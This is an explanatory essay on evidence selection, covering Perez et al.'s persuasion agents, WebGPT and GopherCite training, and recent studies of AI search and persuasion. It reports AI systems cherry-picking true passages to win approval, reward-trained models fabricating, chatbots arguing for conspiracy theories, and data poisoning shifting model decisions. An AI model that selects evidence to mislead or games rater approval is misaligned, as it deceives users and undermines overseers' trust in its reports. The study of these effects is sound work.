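# How persuasive evidence selection can make wrong answers look plausible

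## How true passages can support a wrong answer

Evidence selection means choosing a small part of a source to show a reader, who will use it to answer a question. A publisher does this when it takes the one kind sentence from a mixed review and prints it on a book jacket. A search assistant does it when it answers a question with a few lines from a web page. Even accurately quoted lines can leave the reader with the wrong answer if the lines left out supported a different answer.

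A selector, which can be a person or an AI system, chooses passages from a source that is too long to read in full. A judge, also a person or a model, reads only those passages and decides which of the candidate answers to a question is right.

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) formalized this in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*. They used English reading exams for Chinese students, in which teachers had deliberately made the wrong options plausible. Each answer option had its own selector, called an evidence agent. The agent for answer *i* looked for the set of sentences *E* that maximized *p*(*i* | *E*, question, options), the probability that the judge model gives to answer *i* after reading *E* in place of the passage. Trying every combination of sentences would take too long, so the agent added one sentence at a time, always choosing the one that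 most increased this probability. The objective doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so an agent assigned a wrong answer follows the same rule as the agent assigned the right one.

In 2019 this was a laboratory arrangement, but Google Search now has something close to it. AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results, reach more than 2 billion users. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Overviews mostly paraphrase their sources, so they are less direct evidence than the exam passages, but the reader is in much the same position. Readers can follow links to the sources, but hardly any do. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which users clicked a source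 inside the overview in 1% of visits.

Elections are another current example. A model's training ends well before polling day, so what it tells voters about the state of a race has to come from pages it finds and selects at the time. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced what five models searched for, found and cited when voters asked about that year's US Senate races. The models favored different sources, with Grok leaning on the New York Times and Claude on Wikipedia.

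Research agents are models that run their own searches, open documents and write a cited report. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave a public agent 36 debatable claims, each with a fixed pool of documents, and scored every document by how far it supported or opposed the claim. In each run, they put one side's documents at the top of the search results. After the agent had opened two documents, the average score of those documents fell into a different category (for, against or neutral) from the average of the whole pool in 49% of runs. This figure measures how much a lopsided ranking can skew what an agent reads, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens on the open web. Every citation in a report based on those two documents could still have been accurate.

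### Twenty sentences about a fire

Suppose an inspector's report on a fire has 20 sentences, and the question is whether the fire began in the wiring (answer A) or in the kitchen (answer B). Fourteen sentences favour A and six favour B. Each is twice as likely to appear in the report if the answer it favours is true as if the other is. Before reading the report, the reader considers both answers equally likely. The sentences are independent given the cause, meaning that reading one would not help someone who already knew the cause guess the next.

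Under Bayes' rule, the reader doubles the odds on A for each sentence that favours A and halves them for each sentence that favours B. For the full report that gives

2¹⁴ ÷ 2⁶ = 2⁸ = 256,

or 256 to 1 for the wiring, a probability of about 99.6%.

A selector who wants the reader to believe B shows three of the six kitchen sentences and nothing else. A reader who takes them as a fair sample multiplies 2 × 2 × 2 and gets odds of 8 to 1 for the kitchen, or about 89%. The sentences and the multiplication are accurate, but the reader has ignored how the sentences were chosen, a mistake called selection neglect.

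The selector picks three sentences that point to the kitchen every time, but a random draw would seldom do so. Of the 1,140 ways to draw three sentences from the report's 20, only 20 give three that point to the kitchen, or about one in 57. Roughly four in five draws would leave the reader leaning towards the wiring, as the full report does.

The strength of the case for A also matters very little. If a report has 17 sentences for the wiring and three for the kitchen, the full text gives 16,384 to 1 for the wiring, but the selector can still bring the reader to 8 to 1 for the kitchen by showing only the three kitchen sentences. From those three sentences alone, the reader cannot tell whether the report favours the kitchen or overwhelmingly favours the wiring, though a reader who suspected selection would give them less weight. The selector's only real limit is the number of sentences that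 favour the kitchen. If there are none, the selector cannot support the kitchen by quoting the report accurately.

In real text, sentences differ in strength, and many repeat one another, so three quotations may contain only one fact. A single sentence can also settle the question. If the inspector wrote that the kitchen was undamaged, a selector arguing for "the kitchen" as the answer only has to leave that sentence out.

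### Cherry-picking, shortening and fabrication

Every short answer leaves out most of its source, usually without harm. If the selector had shown two sentences for the wiring and one for the kitchen, the reader would have reached odds of 2 to 1 for the wiring. Those odds are much weaker than 256 to 1, but they still favor the correct answer, so this counts as honest shortening. Cherry-picking means showing true evidence for a conclusion while leaving out evidence that would change the reader's mind.

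Counting a summary's omissions is not enough to determine whether it misleads. Huang and colleagues measured how evenly AI search summaries drew on the sources they cited, and found that Google's overviews under-used social media and forum pages by about 22 percentage points. Those pages may have held the counterevidence, or they may have been repetitive or bad. The researchers say their measure cannot distinguish between these cases.

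Fabrication, by contrast, means inventing evidence or misquoting a source, and it still happens. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of research agents on unsolved biomedical questions, audited citations from three models. Nearly all the citations existed, except those from GLM-5.1, which invented mostly clinical-trial numbers. Of 4,649 real citations, only 37.4% fully supported the claim they stood beside, while 46.7% supported it in part and 15.9% led to the wrong paper. Xu and colleagues ran a similar check on 98,020 claims in Google's overviews. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims, and for another 7.0% the retrievable text did not address the claim.

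These figures measure mismatches between claims and their sources, which a patient reader can catch by opening the source. That check doesn't catch cherry-picking, because a cherry-picked source does match the claim. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepFact* that citation checking confuses support from one text with support from scientific consensus, and that it misses cases where the cited source was cherry-picked. A low rate of unsupported claims therefore suggests little fabrication, but it is almost no evidence of whether the sources were selected fairly.

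Planted documents are a separate problem. Someone puts false material into the source itself, or into a model's training data, and the selector may then quote it in good faith. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false documents and found that the false content pushed a model's later decisions towards the planted answer, even when the model still gave the correct fact when asked directly. A reader who suspects cherry-picking can, with enough time, read the whole source, and the inspector's full report does give the right answer, but reading all of a source that contains planted material may only mislead the reader further.

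### Selection by request and selection by reward

An operator, the company or person running an AI system, sometimes instructs it to favor one side. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a line in its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Fortune, 2025). An xAI cofounder said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it. Grok could follow the instruction without saying anything false, because it only had to leave out one side's evidence.

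Someone other than the operator can also arrange true material so that a model reading it draws the wrong conclusion. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) built social media feeds from truthful fragments, ordered to suggest rumours that no single fragment established. Twelve of the 14 models they tested accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time.

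Training can produce the same kind of selection without anyone asking for it. The usual worry is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is an old OpenAI system, but it shows the steps clearly, and its model chose its own evidence. A version of GPT-3 searched the web, copied extracts from pages as references, and wrote an answer from them. People then compared two answers, each with its own references, and marked which they preferred. The team collected about 21,500 of these comparisons.

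Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the WebGPT team trained a reward model to predict them and replace human raters during training. The reward model scored each answer, and the difference between two scores predicted which answer people would prefer. An answer that scored one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. The team used reinforcement learning to train WebGPT to write higher-scoring answers. They also tried a method without further training, in which WebGPT wrote up to 64 answers to each question and they kept the one with the highest score. The best WebGPT model used this second method, and people preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

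The references were included so that raters could judge accuracy without "a difficult and subjective process of independent research". That is a sensible way to run a rating project, but it also means that the model picks the evidence on which people grade it. One draft might give a wrong answer with three clear extracts that all agree, while another gives the right answer with a less tidy set, including a passage that seems to contradict it. If raters tend to prefer the first draft, the reward model learns to score tidy sets higher, and optimisation makes them more common, even if no one involved, including the model, wants a misleading answer.

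Evidence selection can also become one-sided unintentionally for reasons other than reward. Xiao and colleagues describe how a supporting document found early can lead a research agent to run similar queries, open more documents on the same side and stop before it finds the counterevidence. The user's wording may also matter. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked several deep research tools debate questions worded to favor one side, and counted the answers that did not include points from both sides. These made up 54.7% of answers for GPT-5, 63.1% for YouChat and 94.8% for Copilot. A one-sided answer can be correct, so these are not error rates.

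Misleading selection, whatever its origin, does harm by leading a judge to accept a wrong answer. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right. Suppose a judge sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and accepts 90 of the right and 40 of the wrong. The false positive rate is 40%, and the judge is correct 75% of the time. Now suppose training makes every answer more convincing, and the judge accepts 98 of the right and 55 of the wrong. Someone who counted only approvals would see an improvement, from 130 to 153, but the false positive rate has risen to 55% and the judge's accuracy has fallen to 71.5%.

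### Four views of the risk

Researchers have given four broad answers to how serious this is and what counters it. The most hopeful is that right answers have stronger evidence behind them, so a selector trained to convince will do better with the truth. Consistent with this, Perez and colleagues found that their agents supported right answers more easily than wrong ones. A more pessimistic answer is that rewarding convincing evidence also rewards misleading evidence wherever the judge can't tell them apart, and that more optimisation finds more such cases. Supporters of debate, in which two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers before a judge, expect a rival selector to bring out whatever the other side omitted. Others think readers can allow for omissions if they understand that somebody selected the evidence.

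These views differ on how a judge behaves under pressure, though someone could hold several of them at once. Optimists and pessimists about training can agree that the truth starts with an advantage but disagree about whether that advantage lasts once a selector has practiced on the same judge for thousands of rounds. For debate to work, a rival has to find the missing passage and the judge has to see why it matters. Trust in readers depends on whether people, and the models that increasingly read on their behalf, become suspicious when three true sentences all support the same answer.

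## The view that right answers attract stronger evidence

Optimists argue that an honest account usually holds more evidence for what happened than for what didn't, because events leave traces. The inspector's report had 14 sentences supporting the wiring and six supporting the kitchen. A selector assigned the wiring therefore has more to choose from, and its best sentence will probably be more convincing than the best one for the kitchen. If most sources are like this, a selector will succeed more often when its answer is right, even if it is trained only to convince and not to be honest.

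The evidence agents that Perez and colleagues built are a good test of this view because they could only quote the passage, not argue, flatter or invent. If right answers did better, the reason had to be the passage or what readers thought before seeing any of it.

### How the agents chose their sentences

The experiments used two sets of exam questions. RACE has written passages, such as news and fiction, and four options per question. DREAM is smaller and has informal dialogues and three options. The main judges were two sizes of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, which the researchers trained to answer the questions. With the full passage, BERT-base got 65.4% of RACE questions right and BERT-large 69.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. Other, much cruder judges only compared words. One, TFIDF, counts the words a sentence shares with an answer and gives rare words more weight.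 Another, fastText, compares lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings. Neither got more than a third of RACE questions right.

At each step, an agent adds the sentence that most raises the judge's probability for its answer. A RACE passage in the human tests had about 18 sentences, which allows 816 different sets of three. Adding one sentence at a time takes 18 trials per step, or 54 for three sentences. However, the agent can miss two sentences that are convincing together but weak apart.

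Search agents ran these trials directly, testing every sentence on the judge and keeping the best one. Learned agents chose sentences without consulting the judge. They were BERT-base models that read the passage and scored each sentence. Perez and colleagues trained three kinds. The first predicted which sentence a search agent would pick. The second predicted *p*(*i*), the judge's probability for the assigned answer after reading the sentence, and the third predicted how much the sentence would change that probability.

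Neither method needs an answer key, because the agent only has to predict how the judge will answer. Perez and colleagues present this as a practical advantage, since an agent can keep learning from questions without labelled answers. It also means an agent can become good at convincing people about questions whose answers nobody knows, where a wrong answer is hardest to catch.

The agents could also compete. In a free-for-all, the agents for all the answers each add a sentence to a common pool, taking account of what is already there, and the judge reads the whole pool. In a round robin, the agents meet in pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so each answer takes part in three, and its final score is its average probability over those meetings:

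score(*i*) = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × Σ *p*(*i* | *E*(*i*) ∪ *E*(*j*), question, options), summed over every other answer *j*,

where *n* is the number of answers and *E*(*i*) is the evidence picked by the agent for answer *i*. An agent that wins by leaving something out now has to win against opponents who may quote it. Perez and colleagues saw their work as related to debate, which other researchers had proposed in 2018.

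### What one sentence did to human readers

For the main human test, the researchers took 100 questions from each dataset and had each agent pick one sentence to support every possible answer. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, saw the question, all the options and that one sentence. Five people responded for each combination of question and assigned answer, giving 2,000 responses per agent on RACE and 1,500 on DREAM. The figures below are the percentage of responses that picked the answer the sentence was meant to support.

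| Who chose the sentence | RACE, answer right | RACE, answer wrong | DREAM, answer right | DREAM, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence shown | 52.5 | 15.8 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
| People | 75.1 | 30.4 | 84.9 | 33.5 |
| Search agent, fastText | 74.2 | 24.7 | 75.6 | 24.5 |
| Search agent, BERT-base | 68.4 | 28.4 | 82.5 | 34.6 |
| Search agent, BERT-large | 71.0 | 29.9 | 79.4 | 38.7 |
| Learned agent, predicting *p*(*i*) | 74.6 | 31.1 | 77.3 | 36.3 |

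The learned agent that predicted *p*(*i*) was the most persuasive on RACE. Readers picked the answer it supported 74.6% of the time when that answer was right and 31.1% when it was wrong. Every other agent in the study was also more persuasive when supporting right answers. When people selected the sentences instead, the results were almost the same, at 75.1% and 30.4%. This suggests that the passages, rather than the agent's lack of skill, limited how persuasive one sentence could make a wrong answer.

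The result looks much less reassuring when compared with the first row, where readers saw no sentence from the agent. They picked the right answer 52.5% of the time, and the three wrong options shared the remaining 47.5%, or 15.8% each. The agent's sentence raised acceptance of right answers by about two fifths, to 74.6%, and roughly doubled acceptance of wrong ones, to 31.1%. Readers still accepted right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones, but the sentence produced a larger proportional increase for wrong answers.

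Percentages are awkward to compare when they start from such different places, so it helps to use odds, as in the example of the fire report. On RACE, the learned agent's sentence multiplied the odds on a right answer by about 2.7 and the odds on a wrong answer by about 2.4. By this measure a sentence for the truth was barely stronger than a sentence for a falsehood, and most of the gap between 74.6% and 31.1% was there before anybody read a word of the passage. The same calculation on DREAM gives about 4.5 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones. There the evidence really was much better on the side of the truth. (These figures come from averages over many different questions, so they are rough.)

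Readers could do so well on RACE without the passage partly because the wording of the options gives answers away. One RACE question asks which of four statements about deserts is not true, and one option says that there aren't any living things in them. Sweeping words such as "all", "never" and "there aren't any" often mark a false statement, and here the false statement was the right answer. The judge model picked that option whichever sentence an agent showed it, so the right answer's advantage on this question came from its wording rather than from the evidence.

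The table also shows that the learned agent outperformed the fastText agent mostly by getting wrong answers accepted. The fastText agent chose the sentence most similar in wording to its answer. On RACE, it did almost as well as the learned agent for right answers, 74.2% against 74.6%, but worse for wrong ones, 24.7% against 31.1%. On DREAM, the learned agent gained 1.7 points over fastText on right answers and 11.8 on wrong ones. The difference was smaller for the BERT-base search agent, which gained 6.9 points on right answers in DREAM and 10.1 on wrong ones. These agents are too few and too old to settle whether the pattern continues as selectors improve. Later experiments on more persuasive systems test this directly.

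### Three answers at 99% confidence

One DREAM dialogue shows that a judge's confidence can mean little. A woman asks a man what changes he expects in the next 50 years. He says that people and machines will become hard to tell apart, that "a computer will work like the human brain", and that a copy of a person may go on after the person dies. When she objects, he tells her not to get excited, because it is only his "personal imagination". The question is what the two are talking about. The options are computers in the future, people's imagination, and the correct answer, possible changes in the future.

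A search agent selecting evidence to persuade BERT-large found one sentence for each of three possible answers, and each sentence alone made BERT-large more than 99% confident in the answer it supported. These probabilities don't contradict each other, because BERT-large was given a different sentence each time. But someone who sees only one of the sentences and the resulting probability learns almost nothing from the high confidence, since the agent could have produced it for any of the three answers.

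The dialogue mentions computers and imagination, and a test-writer who wants plausible wrong options will take words from the text. Still, those options describe details of the conversation, and a careful reader who sees only one line might hesitate before choosing one. Across the DREAM questions, when BERT-large's agent supported a wrong answer, people accepted it 38.7% of the time, far less often than one would expect from a judge model's 99% confidence.

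Sentences that don't support an answer can still convince a model of it. In a RACE passage about Yueyang Tower, a historic building in China, a general rebuilt the tower under the name South Tower. The passage also mentions two nearby pavilions, Xianmei and Sanzui. When the judge was asked what the tower was once named, single sentences could push it to answer "Xianmei Tower" or "Sanzui Tower", although according to Perez and colleagues those sentences supported neither name. The judge answered correctly when it had the sentences for all four options together.

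Search agents are prone to this because they try every sentence and keep the one the judge scores highest. Each score reflects the sentence's real bearing on the answer plus some error by the judge, so the sentence an agent keeps will often have a large error in its favor. The more sentences the agent tries, the more chances it has to find one like this. A learned agent has to guess the score from the text. It can learn that a sentence naming South Tower supports "South Tower", but it tends to miss the judge's errors because they are hard to predict.

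The results on RACE fit this explanation. Across right and wrong answers, readers picked the learned agent's answer 42.0% of the time and the BERT-base search agent's 38.4%, although the search agent had direct access to the judge that both were meant to convince. Each agent was also most convincing to its own target judge. On DREAM, the two kinds of agent did about equally well. The researchers suspect that the learned agent had too little data there, since DREAM has only a fourteenth as many training questions as RACE.

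This is only partly reassuring for an optimist. A selector that exploits a judge model's quirks may convince the model but fail with people, so replacing human judges with a model during training would produce odd selections more often than dangerous ones. But the learned agent, which avoided those quirks, led people to wrong RACE answers most often. Evidence selected without model-specific errors can persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones.

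### When every answer has a selector

Perez and colleagues expected that readers who saw evidence for every option at once would prefer the right one. They tested this with a free-for-all, in which each answer's agent supplied one sentence and readers saw all the supplied sentences in their original order. With duplicates removed, readers saw an average of 3.3 out of 18.2 sentences on RACE and 2.4 out of 12.2 on DREAM.

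Readers who saw about a fifth of the text kept about nine tenths of the accuracy they had with all of it. On RACE, they answered 73.2% of questions correctly, compared with 82.3% with the full passage and 52.5% with no passage. On DREAM, they answered 83.8% correctly when the best agents chose the evidence, compared with 93.0% with the full dialogue and 43.3% with no dialogue.

A passage about fires shows how this can work. It says that carelessness causes many big fires and gives examples, including a lighted cigarette and a broken bottle lying on dry grass. When asked what causes many big fires, readers who saw only one agent's sentence picked that agent's answer, whether it was cigarettes, dry grass, fires starting on their own or people's carelessness. Readers who saw all four sentences picked carelessness. Carelessness explains the lighted cigarette, so a reader can accept the sentence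 about the cigarette and still pick carelessness.

The 73.2% is weaker support for selecting by persuasion than it first appears, because the two agents that reached it, TFIDF and fastText, matched the words of each answer. The agents that chose sentences to persuade BERT judges did somewhat worse on RACE, at 65.7% to 72.4%. Readers reached 73.5% with sentences chosen by people.

A much simpler method came close. Perez and colleagues also picked the same share of sentences by their similarity to the question, without looking at the answers. Readers of those sentences got 69.2% right on RACE when the sentences were picked with TFIDF and 69.7% with fastText. On DREAM, the figures were 77.5% and 79.1%. Readers given just the first few sentences of the passage got 61.8% right on RACE and 68.5% on DREAM, so matching sentences to the question helped.

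Each of these percentages is based on 500 responses, with five people answering each of the 100 questions. If the responses were independent, two methods on RACE would have to differ by about 5.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The contest led answer-blind selection on RACE by about 3.5 points. On DREAM the best contest led by 4.7 points, but that figure compares the best of several agents with a simple baseline, and some of the other agents did no better than the baseline.

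Answer-blind selection is therefore a safeguard with a small downside. A selector that isn't told which conclusion to support can't favor it, and readers on these exams lost at most a few points of accuracy. A search assistant could do this by choosing passages before it drafts an answer, with no reward at that stage for convincing the reader.

Blind selection isn't a complete defense, because a question can contain a conclusion. "Why did the fire start in the kitchen?" will match sentences about the kitchen even if the selector isn't built to favor any answer. Word matching can also miss counterevidence that uses different terms. Training can easily undo the blindness too. If raters reward the finished answer, and that reward is used to train the step that picks the passages, the selector is again pushed toward passages that make the answer look good.

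The DREAM results also show that an agent can be more persuasive but less useful. The BERT-large search agent was the best single-sentence persuader. Across all assigned answers, right and wrong, people chose the answer it supported 52.3% of the time, against 50.5% for BERT-base. But in the free-for-all, readers got only 75.0% of questions right with BERT-large's sentences, against 83.8% with BERT-base's. They also did better with either of the two answer-blind methods than with BERT-large.

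Perez and colleagues trace the difference to the single-sentence results. BERT-large was better at supporting wrong answers (38.7% against 34.6%) and slightly worse at supporting right ones (79.4% against 82.5%). Two of the three options on every DREAM question are wrong, so an average over all the options gives success with wrong answers twice the weight of success with the right one. A developer who chose the agent with the higher average would have chosen the one that left readers less accurate. On RACE, by contrast, BERT-large was a little better at supporting both kinds of answer, and its readers were more accurate (72.4% against 69.9%).

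The strongest evidence for this view comes from contests with a model as judge. The researchers trained BERT-base only on RACE passages of up to 12 sentences, then tested it on passages of 27 or more. It got 44.1% right with the full passage, hardly better than the 40.2% a model could get from the question and options alone. It got up to 50.2% when it read only the sentences that competing agents had picked. Random sentences gave 44.7%, so shorter text alone doesn't explain the gain. A judge trained on middle-school questions also did better on high-school ones when it read the agents' selections, improving from 50.7% to 53.0%. In these cases, the agents tried only to persuade, and half or more of them argued for wrong answers, yet a weak judge did better with their selections than with the full passage.

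### How much depends on exam questions

The exams that Perez and colleagues chose gave correct answers less of an advantage than many questions would. They first tried SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a short phrase from the passage. On SQuAD, the agents could learn to convince the judge only when they supported the correct answer. If a question is about when something happened and the passage contains only one date, an agent arguing for another date has nothing to quote. The researchers moved to RACE and DREAM because teachers had written wrong options that a passage could seem to support.

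So the advantage of right answers varies between datasets. It was close to total on SQuAD, large on DREAM, and small on RACE when measured in odds. Contested questions, such as whether a policy worked or a treatment is worth having, are probably more like RACE than SQuAD, because the sources contain real material for several answers. The advantage may be even smaller for these questions than on RACE, since an exam passage is a few hundred words long and a selector working on the open web has far more to choose from.

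In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) introduced OneStopQA, a set of reading questions with three wrong answers each. One is a misreading of the sentences that settle the question, another refers to a different part of the paragraph, and the third has no support in the text. They then trained and tested RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on paragraphs without the sentences that settle the question. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 41.1%, nearly as low as the 37.2% it reached with no paragraph.

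A selector arguing for a wrong answer would leave out the deciding sentences, and doing so removed almost all of the help that the text gave to the right answer. More encouragingly, the remaining text did not push RoBERTa toward the obvious wrong answer. RoBERTa picked the option tied to another part of the paragraph only 14.9% of the time, less often than when it was given no paragraph, even though the text supporting that option was still there. However, nobody had chosen the remaining sentences to persuade, and a selector would also have cut whatever made that option look doubtful.

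The same researchers found faults in RACE that affect both interpretations of Perez's table. A trained model correctly guessed the answers to 47.1% of the questions without the passage, which confirms that much of the correct answers' initial advantage came from the way the questions were written. The researchers also showed each question in a sample to three people, and for 18.3% of these questions all three said there was no single correct answer. Some of the "wrong" answers that readers accepted in 2019 must have been defensible, so 31.1% probably overstates how often they were misled.

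The age of the models also matters, but it is hard to say in which direction. By 2020 RoBERTa answered 82.9% of RACE questions correctly, close to the 88.8% that Berzak and colleagues took as the practical ceiling for such flawed questions. A judge that reads well should less often accept a pavilion in place of a tower. But a selector built on the same model should also find subtler passages, including ones that a careful person would accept.

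### Does the truth still have an advantage against chatbots?

Recent experiments have mostly tested chatbots that argue in conversation, where they can do much more than quote sources. These experiments still bear on the optimists' claim, because if true answers have better evidence, a system that can present all of it should be more persuasive when it argues for true answers than for false ones.

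In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the one behind the 2019 table. People took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with some of them and argued for the right or the wrong option, chosen at random for each question. These participants chose the option Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that option was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong, again a ratio of about two to one.

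People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer, which about doubled the odds of a correct response, and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one, which about halved them. As on RACE, the persuader had about the same effect on the odds in each direction, and the right answers did better mainly because people already leaned towards them.

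If that explanation is correct, the advantage should disappear when readers have no useful opinion to begin with. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, wrote science, logic and probability questions that participants answered no better than chance. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 argued against each person's answer to a question they had been unsure about. It persuaded them 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be random. Across the experiments, arguing for the right answer was more persuasive only when people were very confident in their own answer.

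Both teams tested chatbots that could make things up, and so could offer strong evidence for anything. The optimists' argument is about real evidence, but a persuader may not always stick to it. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that training models purely to persuade from a fixed set of evidence made them misrepresent and fabricate more.

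In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had a chatbot argue for or against it. Fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false. With standard GPT-4o and no rule against lying, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it, so the truth had no clear advantage. When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate claims, promoting the theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0.

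Part of that gap arose because the restricted chatbot failed to promote a theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In many of these, it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. This illustrates the optimistic view well, since a persuader limited to the facts sometimes couldn't make the false case.

When the chatbot did argue for the conspiracies, the truth's advantage shrank to about three points, and the margin of error around that estimate almost included zero. According to Costello and colleagues, the chatbot made its case by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Nearly 6% of its checkable claims were still false, but the conversations whose claims were most accurate raised belief in the conspiracies about as much as the rest.

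## The view that rewarding convincing evidence rewards misleading evidence

A chatbot can mislead people with accurate facts when told to, and pessimists about training argue that a model can also learn to do this without being told. A rater who sees only the evidence a model chose will approve some wrong answers, and training makes the kinds of answers raters approve more common. Researchers who built two early AI systems that quoted their sources made this argument about their own work.

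### Where selection enters training

WebGPT first learned by imitating people who answered about 6,000 questions with a text-only web browser. It learned to copy their commands, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage from a page. Each quoted passage went into a list of references. When the browsing ended, the model wrote its answer using only the question and this list. The rater never saw the passages that the model had read but not quoted.

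Human ratings then influenced which passages were kept. When WebGPT wrote up to 64 answers for the reward model to choose from, it browsed and collected references separately for each one, so choosing an answer also meant choosing its evidence. Nakano and colleagues found that people preferred the answer selected from 64 attempts to a single attempt by the same model 68% of the time.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, described GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with one word-for-word quotation. They built it in a cycle:

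1. The system sends a question to Google Search. Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, reads as much of the results as it can fit and writes an answer followed by a quotation. Software forces the quotation to match the page exactly.
2. Raters compare two answers to the same question, each with its quotation. They mark whether each answer is plausible (a reasonable reply) and supported by the quotation, and which answer they prefer.
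3. The team trains Gopher to imitate the answers that raters marked as both plausible and supported.
4. A reward model learns to predict the raters' preferences, using a training set that grew to 33,242 rated pairs.
5. The team uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores of Gopher's answers, or has Gopher write up to 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

They went through this cycle six times, adding new ratings each time.

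The exact-match rule prevents misquotation, but the model still chooses which passage to quote. GopherCite also writes its answer before the quotation, so it picks a passage to fit a conclusion it has already stated. Answer-blind selection, which did nearly as well as competing agents on exam questions, instead picks passages without considering an answer.

Menick and colleagues gave the reward model the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the document, so that it would work from the same material as a human user. As a result, a quotation earned the same score whether the next sentence in the document confirmed or contradicted it.

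Menick and colleagues told raters that the evidence must be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters also had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, but that helps only with subjects they already know.

Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewarded models for cherry-picking whatever sources would persuade the raters, whether or not the selection was fair to the evidence as a whole. They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. Menick and colleagues wrote that verified quotations don't rule out cherry-picking. A quotation from one study may convince a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. Both teams suggested debate as a possible remedy.

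### Supported answers that were false

GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, show that answers judged to be supported are often untrue. Menick and colleagues had people judge the same answers in two ways. When raters saw each answer with its quotation, they marked 59.3% as supported and plausible. When raters saw each answer without its quotation, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, they marked only 22.2% as truthful and informative. So at least three in five of the answers that passed with a quotation failed the second test. Nearly all the answers were informative, so most of those that failed did so because they were judged untruthful.

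When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen do this.

These quotations are read out of context, but they are weak evidence of cherry-picking. Readers can tell without the rest of the Red Bull page that the drink doesn't make wings grow, and the raters' comments suggest they knew the claims weren't literally true. Much of the gap between 59.3% and 22.2% may come from raters who didn't believe an answer but approved it because the quotation matched it.

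The examples do show a bias that better instructions wouldn't fully remove. Menick and colleagues point out that if no page says Red Bull can't give you wings, a system that must quote a source can't support the true answer. But when asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because it found an article debunking the 10% myth. Rewarding quoted support therefore favors claims that someone has written down, and many true statements, especially about things that don't happen, appear on no page.

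WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. The two teams used different raters and procedures, so the results are only roughly comparable. Nakano and colleagues think it helped that they told their raters to consider how trustworthy the sources were.

### How approval can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, and 70 are right. Raters approve 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Further training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so raters approve 60% of those too.

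| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 42 of 70 | 42 of 70 |
| Wrong answers approved | 9 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Total approval | 51% | 60% |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 82% | 70% |

A team that tracked only approval would see a gain of nine points, but a user who relied on approved answers would now be wrong 30% of the time instead of 18%. Approval would also no longer help the user pick out right answers, because 70% of approved answers would be right, the same share as among all answers.

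Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the approval rate for right answers and *b* the approval rate for wrong ones. Then

total approval = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*,

and the odds that an approved answer is right are

(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*a* / *b*).

Total approval goes up when either *a* or *b* goes up, but approved answers become more reliable only if *a* grows by a larger proportion than *b*. At the start, *a* is twice *b*. Once raters approve more than half of the wrong answers, that's no longer possible, because *a* can't exceed 100%. If training raised *a* to 90% and *b* to 60%, users would benefit from getting 63 approved right answers instead of 42. But they would also get 18 approved wrong answers instead of nine, and the share of approved answers that are right would fall to 78%.

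The reward for being right also shrinks. Correcting one wrong answer raises expected approvals by *a* − *b*. Correcting ten would have added three approvals before the extra training, but would add none afterwards.

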